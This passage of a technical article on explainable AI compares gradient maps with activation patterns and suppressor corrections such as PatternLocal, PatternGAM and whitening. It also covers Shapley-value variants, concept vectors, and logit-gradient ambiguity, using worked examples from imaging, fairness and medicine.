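On whole maps, PatternLocal did worse than plain gradients and even the edge filter. With the threshold, it had the lowest distance, but integrated gradients placed a larger share of its importance on the lesions on average. These shares varied greatly between images. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks does not fit the whole-map scores.

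LIME is the fairest comparison because it also used superpixels, which can't follow the outline of a lesion exactly. PatternLocal was only slightly better than LIME on whole maps but much better when only scores above the threshold were counted. It marked an average of 2.5 superpixels per scan above the threshold, compared with 4.5 for LIME. This suggests the conversion removes some false positives among the strongest scores.

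The final version of *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* adds a test on EEG recordings of imagined movements and describes the resulting explanations as physiologically plausible. Plausibility is weaker evidence than a benchmark score because nobody knows the true pattern in these recordings.

PatternLocal also needs training data in which each position means the same thing in every image. Brain scans taken from a standard angle satisfy this reasonably well. In ordinary photographs, a patch that covers a dog's ear in one image may cover grass in the next, and a covariance calculated across them describes neither. Gjølbye and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the need for enough training examples near the input. Even the scans had too few examples for their size, with 2,500 training images of 16,384 pixels each, which was one reason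 for using superpixels.

### PatternGAM and PatternQLR

Some nonlinear models don't need a linear stand-in. A *generalised additive model* (GAM) passes each feature through its own curve and adds up the results:

$$g(\hat y) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_D(x_D).$$

Here $\hat y$ is the prediction, and $g$ converts it to a scale where adding makes sense, such as the log-odds of a disease. Some versions also include functions of two features. Such models are considered interpretable without further tools because anyone can plot and inspect the curves.

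The curves of an additive model have the same problem as linear weights. Suppose that $x_1 = y + e^2$ and $x_2 = e$, where $e$ is a disturbance independent of $y$. The best additive model for predicting $y$ is $x_1 - x_2^2$, so the curve for feature 2 is a downward-opening parabola. If $y$ were the severity of a disease, a doctor might conclude from this curve that extreme values of feature 2 protect against the disease, although the feature is unrelated to it.

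Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend patterns to these models. Their idea, as Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) set it out in slides with the same title, is to treat the output of each curve as a feature:

$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(f_i(x_i),\, g(\hat y)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(g(\hat y)\big)}.$$

In the example, the model's output is $y$. The covariance of $-e^2$ with $y$ is zero, so feature 2 gets a pattern entry of 0, and feature 1 gets 1.

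An additive model can also find relationships that the ordinary linear pattern misses. Suppose that a quarter of patients have a low temperature ($x = -1$), half have a normal one ($x = 0$) and a quarter have a high one ($x = 1$), and that both extremes are equally dangerous. If the risk is $x^2$, its covariance with $x$ is zero, so temperature would look irrelevant in a linear pattern. An additive model can learn the curve $f(x) = x^2$, which has a covariance of 0.25 with the risk.

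The entries $a_i$ are hard to compare, because the raw curves can have any scale. PatternGAM therefore fits a logistic regression for each feature, with that feature's curve as the only input:

$$f_i^{\text{Pattern}}(x_i) = b_i f_i(x_i) + d_i.$$

If the feature is a suppressor, $b_i$ is zero and the corrected curve is flat. The curve's standard deviation can serve as a single importance score for the feature.

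Rescaling changes a curve's height and direction but not its shape, which is a problem when one feature both carries signal and cancels noise. Let $u$ and $v$ be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, both Gaussian, and let

$$y = u + v, \qquad x_1 = v + u^2, \qquad x_2 = u.$$

The additive model $x_1 + (x_2 - x_2^2)$ predicts $y$ perfectly. In its curve for feature 2, $x_2$ is signal and $-x_2^2$ only cancels the $u^2$ in feature 1. Regressing $y$ on this curve alone gives a multiplier of $1/3$; ordinary regression is enough here because $y$ isn't a class. The corrected curve, $(x_2 - x_2^2)/3$, rises until $x_2 = 0.5$ and then falls, whereas the average of $y$ keeps rising with $x_2$. A new curve fitted to feature 2 alone would show the steady rise, but it would contain no information about how the model uses the feature.

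On the XAI-TRIS benchmark, Clark and colleagues report significant improvements over popular attribution methods and over the usual reading of additive models. They scored the maps with a new version of the earth mover's distance that ignores missed pixels, so it measures false positives but not whether a map is complete.

They also applied the method to COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, and to the hospital records in MIMIC-IV. Among the features of a model that predicts deaths in MIMIC-IV, the slides by Clark and colleagues distinguish three cases:

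| Label in the slides | Alone | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Classical suppressor | Uninformative | Used |
| Negative suppressor | Somewhat informative | Used in the opposite direction |
| Indirect cause | Informative | Not used |

The last two correspond to the channel whose weight was negative at a noise correlation of 0.8 and zero at 0.5. The statistics are not enough to justify the label "indirect cause". Under the causal rules of Weichwald and colleagues, such a result can at most rule out a direct cause, and the feature could instead share a cause with the outcome.

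PatternQLR makes a similar correction for polynomial models, which add up powers and products of features. Products matter for tasks like XOR. If two shapes have signs $t$ and $l$, each +1 or −1 at random, and the class is $y = tl$, then neither sign covaries with the class, but their product has a covariance of 1 with it. A pattern that includes products can therefore detect the pair, but it doesn't determine how to divide the credit between the two shapes, which a picture with one score per pixel requires.

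### Whitening before training

All of these methods correct the explanation after training. Whitening instead changes the data beforehand so that the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Their covariance matrix is then the identity, so the least-squares filter equals the pattern. But the new features are mixtures of the old ones, and whether this solves the problem depends on what each mixture contains.

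*The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, by Clark and colleagues, compares five transforms. *Sphering*, *symmetric orthogonalisation* and *optimal signal preservation* are closely related and change all features symmetrically. *Cholesky whitening* goes through the features in order. It only rescales the first, and removes from each later feature whatever the earlier ones can predict. *Partial regression* removes from every feature whatever all the others can predict. It is not strictly a whitening method, because the resulting features can still be correlated.

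The original two-channel example, with $x_1 = y + e$ and $x_2 = e$, shows how differently they behave.

| Transform | New feature 1 | New feature 2 | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $y + e$ | $e$ | (1, −1) |
| Sphering | $0.8y + 0.2e$ | $-0.6y + 0.27e$ | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Cholesky, channel 1 first | $0.32y + 0.32e$ | $-0.95y + 0.11e$ | (0.32, −0.95) |
| Cholesky, channel 2 first | $y$ | $0.33e$ | (1, 0) |
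| Partial regression | $y$ | $-0.9y + 0.1e$ | (1, 0) |

After sphering, the filter and the pattern are both $(0.8, -0.6)$. The second weight now correctly indicates that the new feature 2 contains the target. It becomes misleading when someone draws it at the position of the old channel 2, as happens in a map of the original image.

Partial regression gives the new feature 2 a weight of zero, even though that feature accounts for 90% of the variation in $y$. The zero weight agrees with the paper's proof that partial regression removes the suppressor from the best model for two features. The new feature 1 is $x_1 - x_2$, so the transform has already subtracted the disturbance and the model has nothing left to cancel. Partial regression therefore moves the noise cancellation from the model into the preparation of the data. If we count that preparation as part of the model, the gradient with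 respect to the original channels is again $(1, -1)$, as it is for every row of the table.

The paper finds that none of the other four transforms removes the suppressor, but this result depends on the order of the features in Cholesky whitening. The suppressor's replacement gets three times the weight of the other feature if the informative channel comes first, as in the paper, but zero weight if the suppressor comes first. With real data, nobody knows in advance which order is right.

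Clark and colleagues tested the transforms on 8 × 8 versions of the four XAI-TRIS tasks. They trained the original benchmark's three kinds of classifier on data with smoothed noise, with and without each transform, and applied sixteen attribution methods, including plain gradients. Averaged over methods and tasks, the three symmetric transforms brought the attribution maps nearly to the level reached on white noise. Cholesky whitening and partial regression helped least. The benefit varied a lot, and some methods did not improve consistently.

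Partial regression, which succeeds in theory, was thus among the worst transforms in practice, and the symmetric transforms, which fail in theory, were the best. With two features and one disturbance, partial regression can isolate the signal exactly. But a 64-pixel image has more separate sources of variation, and regressing a background pixel on the other 63 pixels can leave part of the tetromino in the remainder. The symmetric transforms keep each new pixel close to the old one, so a map drawn at the old positions makes more sense.

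Salience may explain some of the improvement. Whitening undoes much of the smoothing in the background, which also sharpens the edges of the tetromino. Methods that respond to conspicuous objects would then do better even if the model still used suppressors. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

Whitening also requires training a new model on the transformed data, so it can't explain a model that is already in use. It removes only linear dependence between features, and a nonlinear model can exploit other kinds.

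### Concept vectors in hidden layers

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers at each layer, called the hidden activations. A *concept vector* is a direction in the space of these activations that stands for something people recognise, such as stripes or a watermark. To find one, researchers can collect activations for images with and without the concept, train a linear classifier to tell them apart, and use its weights as the direction. These weights are a filter, so they depend on the noise in the activations as well as on the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde et al., 2025) replaces these weights with the pattern.

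For a concept that is either present or absent, this pattern is very simple. Let $h$ be the activations, let $c$ be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and let $p$ be the share of examples with the concept. If $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average activations with and without it, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p(1-p)} = m_1 - m_0.$$

The pattern of the label is the difference between the class means. Researchers who study language models already use a pattern when they take the difference between the average activations for two kinds of prompt as a direction, as they often do. The pattern of a classifier's output can differ from the label's pattern, but the two were almost the same in the language models that Mehrafarin and Konstas studied. The classifier's weights pointed in a very different direction.

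The better direction depends on what it is used for. Suppose the activations of a hidden layer are $(y + e, e)$, where $y$ is +1 if a concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and $e$ is +3 or −3.

| Task | With the weights (1, −1) | With the pattern (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the concept | Reads $y$ exactly | Reads $y + e$, whose sign is wrong half of the time |
| Add the concept to (2, 3) | (3, 2), which never occurs in the data | (4, 3), which is what the network produces when the concept is present |
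| Remove the concept | $(e + 0.5y,\; e + 0.5y)$ | $(e, e)$ |

In the second row, both changes raise the classifier's output from −1 to +1. Adding the weights also lowers channel 2, so a later layer that reads the disturbance there will respond to a change unrelated to the concept. In the last row, the weights column removes the component of the activations along the weights, which leaves half of the concept in each channel. The pattern column uses the filter to measure $y$ and the pattern to subtract it, so a clean removal needs both vectors. In the language models, the weights and the patterns point in such different directions that the choice between them should matter. Mehrafarin and Konstas did not try interventions with the weights, so their study doesn't show how much better interventions with the pattern work.

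A difference of means includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples. Suppose a researcher wants the direction for a watermark that appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. One channel records the watermark and another the animal, each as +1 or −1. With equal numbers of dogs and cats, the average of the watermark channel differs by 2 between images with and without the watermark, and the average of the animal channel differs by 1.2. The pattern is therefore proportional to $(1, 0.6)$, although the classifier's weights would be $(1, 0)$. Subtracting the watermark along this pattern would also change the animal channel. Researchers can avoid this by choosing examples in which the watermark is equally common on dogs and cats, or by comparing the same photographs with and without it. For language models, they can use prompts that differ in the concept and in as little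 else as possible.

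## What a gradient map can be taken to show

Everyone agrees that the gradient of the two-channel model is $(1, -1)$, but people disagree about whether a map that marks channel 2 as important is wrong. They also disagree about what "important" should mean, and a map can be right under one definition and wrong under another.

### The statistical association property

In their 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues argue that such a map is wrong for most purposes people have in mind. Their criterion is the statistical association property, the scoring rule behind most benchmarks described earlier. It requires every marked feature to depend on the target, but it doesn't require every such feature to be marked. A blank map has the property, and so does a map of each feature's covariance with the target, which doesn't involve the model. Haufe and colleagues therefore call the property necessary but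 not sufficient.

A gradient map can mislead people if it doesn't guarantee that the features it marks as important are related to the target. A radiologist will probably trust a cancer diagnosis if the map marks tissue that looks cancerous, and may reject the model if the map marks tissue unrelated to cancer. If that tissue is a suppressor, meaning the model uses it to cancel noise, the radiologist rejects the model for doing this well. A biologist who uses the map to look for new disease markers may spend months on a feature unrelated to the disease. Someone who wants to change an outcome may change a feature that cannot affect it. All three assume that "important" means "related to the target".

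Haufe and colleagues do not extend this to every use. They accept that no single explanation can serve a regulator checking for discrimination, a physician checking for biological relevance, and a developer who wants to drop unneeded inputs. The developer has to know which features the model uses, and would be worse off with a map that leaves out suppressors, because deleting channel 2 where the map is blank would make the predictions much worse.

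### The case for mapping the model

On the opposing view, an explanation of a model should describe the model, whatever the data are like. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced integrated gradients in 2017, expressed part of this view as an axiom called *sensitivity*. If an input and its reference differ in only one feature and get different predictions, that feature must have a nonzero score. If the output does not depend on a feature, its score must be zero.

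In the two-channel example, no method can satisfy both this axiom and the statistical association property. The input $(4, 3)$ and the reference $(4, 0)$ differ only in channel 2 and give outputs of 1 and 4, so the axiom requires a nonzero score for channel 2, even though that channel is independent of the target. However, this contradiction depends on a reference that never occurs in the data, since no two of the four possible inputs differ in channel 2 alone. Haufe and colleagues reply that axioms like this are meaningful sanity checks but don't establish whether an explanation is correct or useful for a purpose.

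Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a causal argument for the model-centred view in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They discuss Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. Calculating the expected output requires a rule for filling in the features that are still hidden. *Observational* Shapley values use the distribution of the hidden features given the known ones, while *interventional* Shapley values use their usual distribution, regardless of the known ones.

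Janzing and colleagues give the example of a model that returns its first input, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, on data where $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$ and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Observational values split this difference equally, 0.25 each, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Interventional values give 0.5 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. They consider only the second answer correct, because they distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Blood pressure may be a cause or an effect of a disease, but the number typed into the computer is always a cause of the computer's output. For a linear model, each feature's interventional value is its weight times its deviation from the average, as in the usual form of SHAP.

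Janzing and colleagues wrote before Wilming and colleagues proposed the statistical association property, so they weren't replying to it. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* is closer to a reply, although it does not mention Haufe's group. The essay argues against "explainability perfectionism", the refusal to use a method because it misleads in some situations. It would instead judge a method by whether it does more good than harm in practice, which it admits is nearly impossible to measure. As evidence that SHAP is connected to what models do, it points out that SHAP values for a linear model reproduce the coefficients. Both sides agree that SHAP calculates this, but Haufe and colleagues consider the coefficients themselves misleading.

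### The mirror-image error

Patterns make the opposite error, which already appeared with two correlated brain processes. In a simpler case, channel 1 records the signal perfectly and channel 2 records it with independent noise:

$$x_1 = s, \qquad x_2 = s + n,$$

where $s$ and $n$ both have variance 1. The best weights for predicting $s$ are $(1, 0)$, so changing channel 2 never changes the output. The covariance of both channels with the output is 1, so the pattern is $(1, 1)$ and marks channel 2 as strongly as channel 1. The pattern has the statistical association property, but it breaks the second half of the sensitivity axiom.

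The table compares four kinds of map on both examples. It assumes Gaussian variables, with variances of 1 for $y$ and 9 for $e$ in the suppressor example.

| Map | Suppressor example, input (4, 3) | Mirror image, input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (filter) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Pattern | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Interventional Shapley values | (4, −3) | (1, 0) |
| Observational Shapley values | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.75, 0.25) |

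Observational Shapley values are nonzero for both the suppressor and the channel that the model ignores, although they are often described as "true to the data". In the suppressor example, $x_1 = 4$ alone gives an expected output of 0.4, and adding $x_2 = 3$ raises it to 1. Channel 2 adds 0.6 when it comes second and nothing when it comes first, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3.

Martin and Haufe change the Shapley calculation to avoid this. When they score a feature, they treat the others as set by hand instead of observed. Setting channel 1 by hand cuts its connection to the target, so channel 2 no longer provides any information and scores 0. Channel 1 still scores 0.7, because its reading is more informative when the disturbance is known. The feature that becomes cleaner thus gets the credit for noise cancellation. In one of their simulations, ordinary Shapley values made a high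 body mass index look protective against diabetes, and the new values reversed this. However, the new scores no longer add up to the output, and someone has to supply or estimate a causal diagram. The diagram requires each feature to have a fixed meaning, which pixels in photographs lack.

Both errors come from confusing gradients with patterns. A gradient describes how the output responds to a changed input, while a pattern describes how an input varies with the output.

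### Matching the map to the use

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between the two kinds of Shapley value depends on the application. The choice between gradients and patterns also depends on the application.

| Use | Gradient | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effect of a changed input | Suitable | Unsuitable |
| Finding shortcuts | Shows what the model responds to | Shows what varies with the output |
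| Checking a protected attribute | Tests for direct use | Tests for unequal average outputs |
| Scientific discovery | Suitable for some causes of the target | Suitable for some effects of the target |
| Advice to a person | Only for changing the output | Unsuitable |

The gradient of a linear model gives the exact change in output for any change in input, and the effects of several changes add up. If the sensor for channel 2 breaks and always reads 0, the output becomes $y + e$, which predicts $y$ poorly. An engineer who had only the pattern $(1, 0)$ would see no reason to protect that sensor. Someone could also manipulate the output through channel 2. These are good reasons to include suppressors in a map of the model.

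A model has learned a shortcut when it responds to a feature that predicts the target in the training data but may not do so elsewhere, like the watermark that appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats. The gradient alone can't distinguish a shortcut from a suppressor. Clark and colleagues point out that a network may respond to a watermark as a nuisance, which is not shortcut learning. Nor is the pattern enough by itself, since it doesn't show whether the model responds to the feature. A model that recognises the animals perfectly and ignores the watermark still has a pattern entry of 0.6 for it, because the watermark varies with the correct answer.

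A feature with nonzero entries in both maps could be a shortcut, but it could equally be a reliable sign of the target. Neither map shows whether its relationship to the target will hold in new data. A more direct approach is to test the model on data where the feature is distributed differently, which is how the watermark study showed that its networks had learned the shortcut.

### Protected attributes

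A hiring model shows why auditors may need both maps. Let $q$ be an applicant's ability, with variance 1, and let $g$ be +1 or −1 for two equally large groups with the same distribution of ability. A test favours one group, so the model receives

$$x_1 = q + 2g, \qquad x_2 = g.$$

The best weights are $(1, -2)$, and the output is $q$. In the gradient map, group membership looks twice as important as the test score, although the model uses group membership only to remove the test's bias. The output is independent of the group, and the pattern entry for group membership is zero.

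Suppose an auditor sees the gradient map and has group membership removed from the model's inputs. The best remaining model is $0.2x_1 = 0.2q + 0.4g$. Its average prediction is now 0.8 higher for one group than for the other, although the two groups have the same abilities. The model no longer has a weight on group membership, so its gradient can't reveal the problem, but the covariance between the output and $g$ has risen from 0 to 0.4.

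Haufe and colleagues make the same distinction for hiring models, and Clark and colleagues argue that a model predicting whether offenders will reoffend may be better if it includes race or sex solely to remove their influence. Whether that is acceptable depends on the rule. The first model breaks a rule against any use of the attribute, because changing $g$ from −1 to +1 while keeping the test score fixed lowers the prediction by 4. It satisfies a rule against unequal average predictions, which the second model breaks. The example also assumes that the training data record ability fairly. If past managers rated one group unfairly, a model could accurately reproduce their bias.

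Chen, Janizek and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from the age, income, blood pressure and waist size of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional Shapley value was zero, but its observational value was nonzero because it correlates with the inputs. They suggest using observational values to find out whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded, though they note that a simple correlation analysis can also find inputs that stand in for that feature. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares both kinds of Shapley value in a fairness audit on four prediction tasks from US census data.

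### Discovery and advice

For scientific discovery, the choice between the pattern and the filter depends partly on the direction of cause and effect. If a stimulus produces brain activity, the pattern shows where the activity varies with the stimulus, while the filter also gives weight to noise channels. If the features cause the target, the filter can be the better map.

The gene experiment by Chen, Janizek and colleagues is an example of the second case, although they present it as a reason to be "true to the data". They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response by summing 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise, and trained a lasso model to predict it. Ranking the genes by observational Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. The lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, so it can leave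 out a causal gene that still receives credit under observational values.

This advantage comes from limited data. With enough data, unpenalised least squares would give the 40 causal genes equal weights and all others zero, whereas the pattern would still mark every gene correlated with one of the 40. Even in the experiment, a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes did about as well with interventional values. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

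The problem that XOR poses for the statistical association property also arises in discovery. Haufe and colleagues describe the hope of finding that a disease depends on a complex interaction of several unknown genetic factors. If no factor is informative alone, their definition of the property would rule out marking any of them. Martin and Haufe accept that considering one feature at a time is therefore insufficient. A requirement about groups of features would have to allow such interactions but still exclude suppressors, which also become informative only in combination with another feature. Martin and Haufe use causal knowledge to tell the two apart.

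Advice to a person is harder still, because the person usually wants a different outcome and not merely a different prediction. In the breakfast example by Martin and Haufe, the log-odds of diabetes are approximately

$$0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 109),$$

where $G$ is the glucose reading and $C$ the carbohydrates eaten. The derivative with respect to $C$ is −0.16, so a gradient map might suggest eating more. Raising $C$ by 10 would lower the log-odds by 1.6 if $G$ stayed the same. But a larger breakfast also raises $G$ by 4, which adds 1.6 back, so the advice changes neither the disease nor the prediction. Overstating the breakfast on a form would change the prediction, because that alters $C$ alone.

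The pattern marks glucose and leaves out breakfast, but it can't support advice about what to change either. Glucose is an effect of diabetes in this example, so lowering the reading would not remove the disease. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues showing that such advice generally requires perfect knowledge of the causal model.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues find interventional Shapley values better for applicants who want a loan. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of value, and set up to ten of the highest-ranked features to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. It was bound to, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the log-odds by exactly that feature's interventional value. The test measured the bank's prediction, not whether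 the applicant would repay the loan.

### What carries over to deep networks

A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums is linear as long as the same neurons stay active. The inputs that activate the same set of neurons form a region, within which the network computes

$$f(x) = w_R^\top x + b_R,$$

with weights $w_R$ and a constant $b_R$ that belong to the region. The gradient there is $w_R$, so it is a local filter. It gives the exact effect of any change that keeps the input inside the region, which may be a very small change.

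Part of the argument about noise cancellation holds for any smooth function. Suppose that a disturbance moves the input along a direction $v$ and that the network's output does not change when this happens. Then the derivative in that direction is zero:

$$v^\top \nabla f(x) = 0.$$

The gradient must be perpendicular to the distractor, just like the weights of the two-channel model. In the three-feature example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, the distractor entered the features along $(1, -1, 1)$ and the ideal model removed it completely, so the gradient always satisfied $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 0$.

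What doesn't carry over is the proof that a well-trained model must cancel the disturbance. Least squares has one best set of weights for the two-channel data, but a nonlinear model can predict $y$ perfectly from channel 1 alone. The four possible readings of channel 1 are all different:

| $x_1$ | −4 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

A small ReLU network can connect these points with straight lines. Between $x_1 = 2$ and $x_1 = 4$ its gradient is $(1, 0)$, so the suppressor's component is zero. The network is as accurate as the linear model on the training data, but it has only memorised the two strengths of the disturbance. If $e$ were 2 and $y$ were +1, $x_1$ would be 3 and the network would output 0, halfway between the classes, while the linear model would still be right.

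If the disturbance varied continuously in strength, this solution would not work, and a good network would have to use channel 2. Real disturbances usually do vary continuously, so cancellation is plausible in deep networks, but a network's accuracy does not prove that its gradient shows cancellation. The VGG-16 measurements support a difference between filters and patterns for individual neurons, but they don't show how much of the whole network's gradient comes from noise cancellation.

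### Gradients that the predictions do not determine

Gradients in classifiers can also vary for a reason unrelated to the data. A network with several classes computes a score for each class, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same number, so no probability changes. But it also adds the gradient of $g$ to the gradient of each logit. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) concludes that the gradient of a single logit can be changed arbitrarily without affecting any prediction. Many gradient maps, including those of Simonyan and colleagues, use a single logit.

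In the two-channel example, let the logits be $x_1 - x_2$ for the positive class and $x_2 - x_1$ for the negative class. The table shows how the gradient of the positive logit changes when we add the same term to both logits.

| Added to both logits | Gradient of the positive logit | Gradient of the difference between the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, −1) | (2, −2) |
| $x_2$ | (1, 0) | (2, −2) |
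| $-4x_2$ | (1, −5) | (2, −2) |

All three classifiers make identical predictions, yet a map of the positive logit could hide the suppressor or make it five times as bright as the signal. Maps of the difference between the logits, or of the probabilities, don't have this problem. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the same point with two networks that behave identically around an input.

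Probabilities have their own drawback, which is that their gradients shrink when the network is confident. At a probability of 0.999, the gradient in the example is only about $(0.002, -0.002)$. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small irregularities from training can then dominate the gradient of the loss, the error measure used in training. A ripple of height 0.001 changes the loss by at most 0.001, but if it repeats quickly enough, it can change the derivative by 10.

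These constructions show what is possible rather than what training usually produces, and in practice gradient maps often highlight recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as an *implicit density model*, which assigns higher values to inputs that look typical of a class. The gradient then points towards images more typical of the class, and it looks meaningful if the implicit model resembles the real distribution of images.

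A good density model would not turn the gradient into a pattern. For a Gaussian class with mean $\mu_+$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the gradient of the log-density is

$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - x).$$

It still contains the inverse covariance. At the centre of the other class it equals $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, which is the LDA filter.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested their suggestion on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They trained one network in the usual way, a second with a term that improves its implicit density model, a third with a term that makes that model worse, and a fourth with a penalty on large gradients. They then took the pixels that had the smallest gradients, replaced them with the image's average, and measured accuracy. If a gradient map is good, replacing these pixels should reduce accuracy only slightly. The gradients of the second and fourth networks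 did best, and those of the third did worst.

This could simply mean that some networks tolerate missing pixels better, so they also used all four sets of gradients to choose pixels for the ordinary network. Gradients from the second and fourth networks again did better than the ordinary network's own. A map can therefore score well on this test by identifying which parts of an image matter for the task, even if it comes from a different network. This supports the suggestion that image structure shapes gradient maps, but it does not separate the effect of image structure from that of noise cancellation.

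Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid maps of logit gradients, or use them only for networks trained like the second or fourth. In a linear model, the fourth network's penalty would be the ridge penalty, which reduces noise cancellation. In their experiment, this penalty lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.6%, and the term that improved the density model lowered it to 72.2%.
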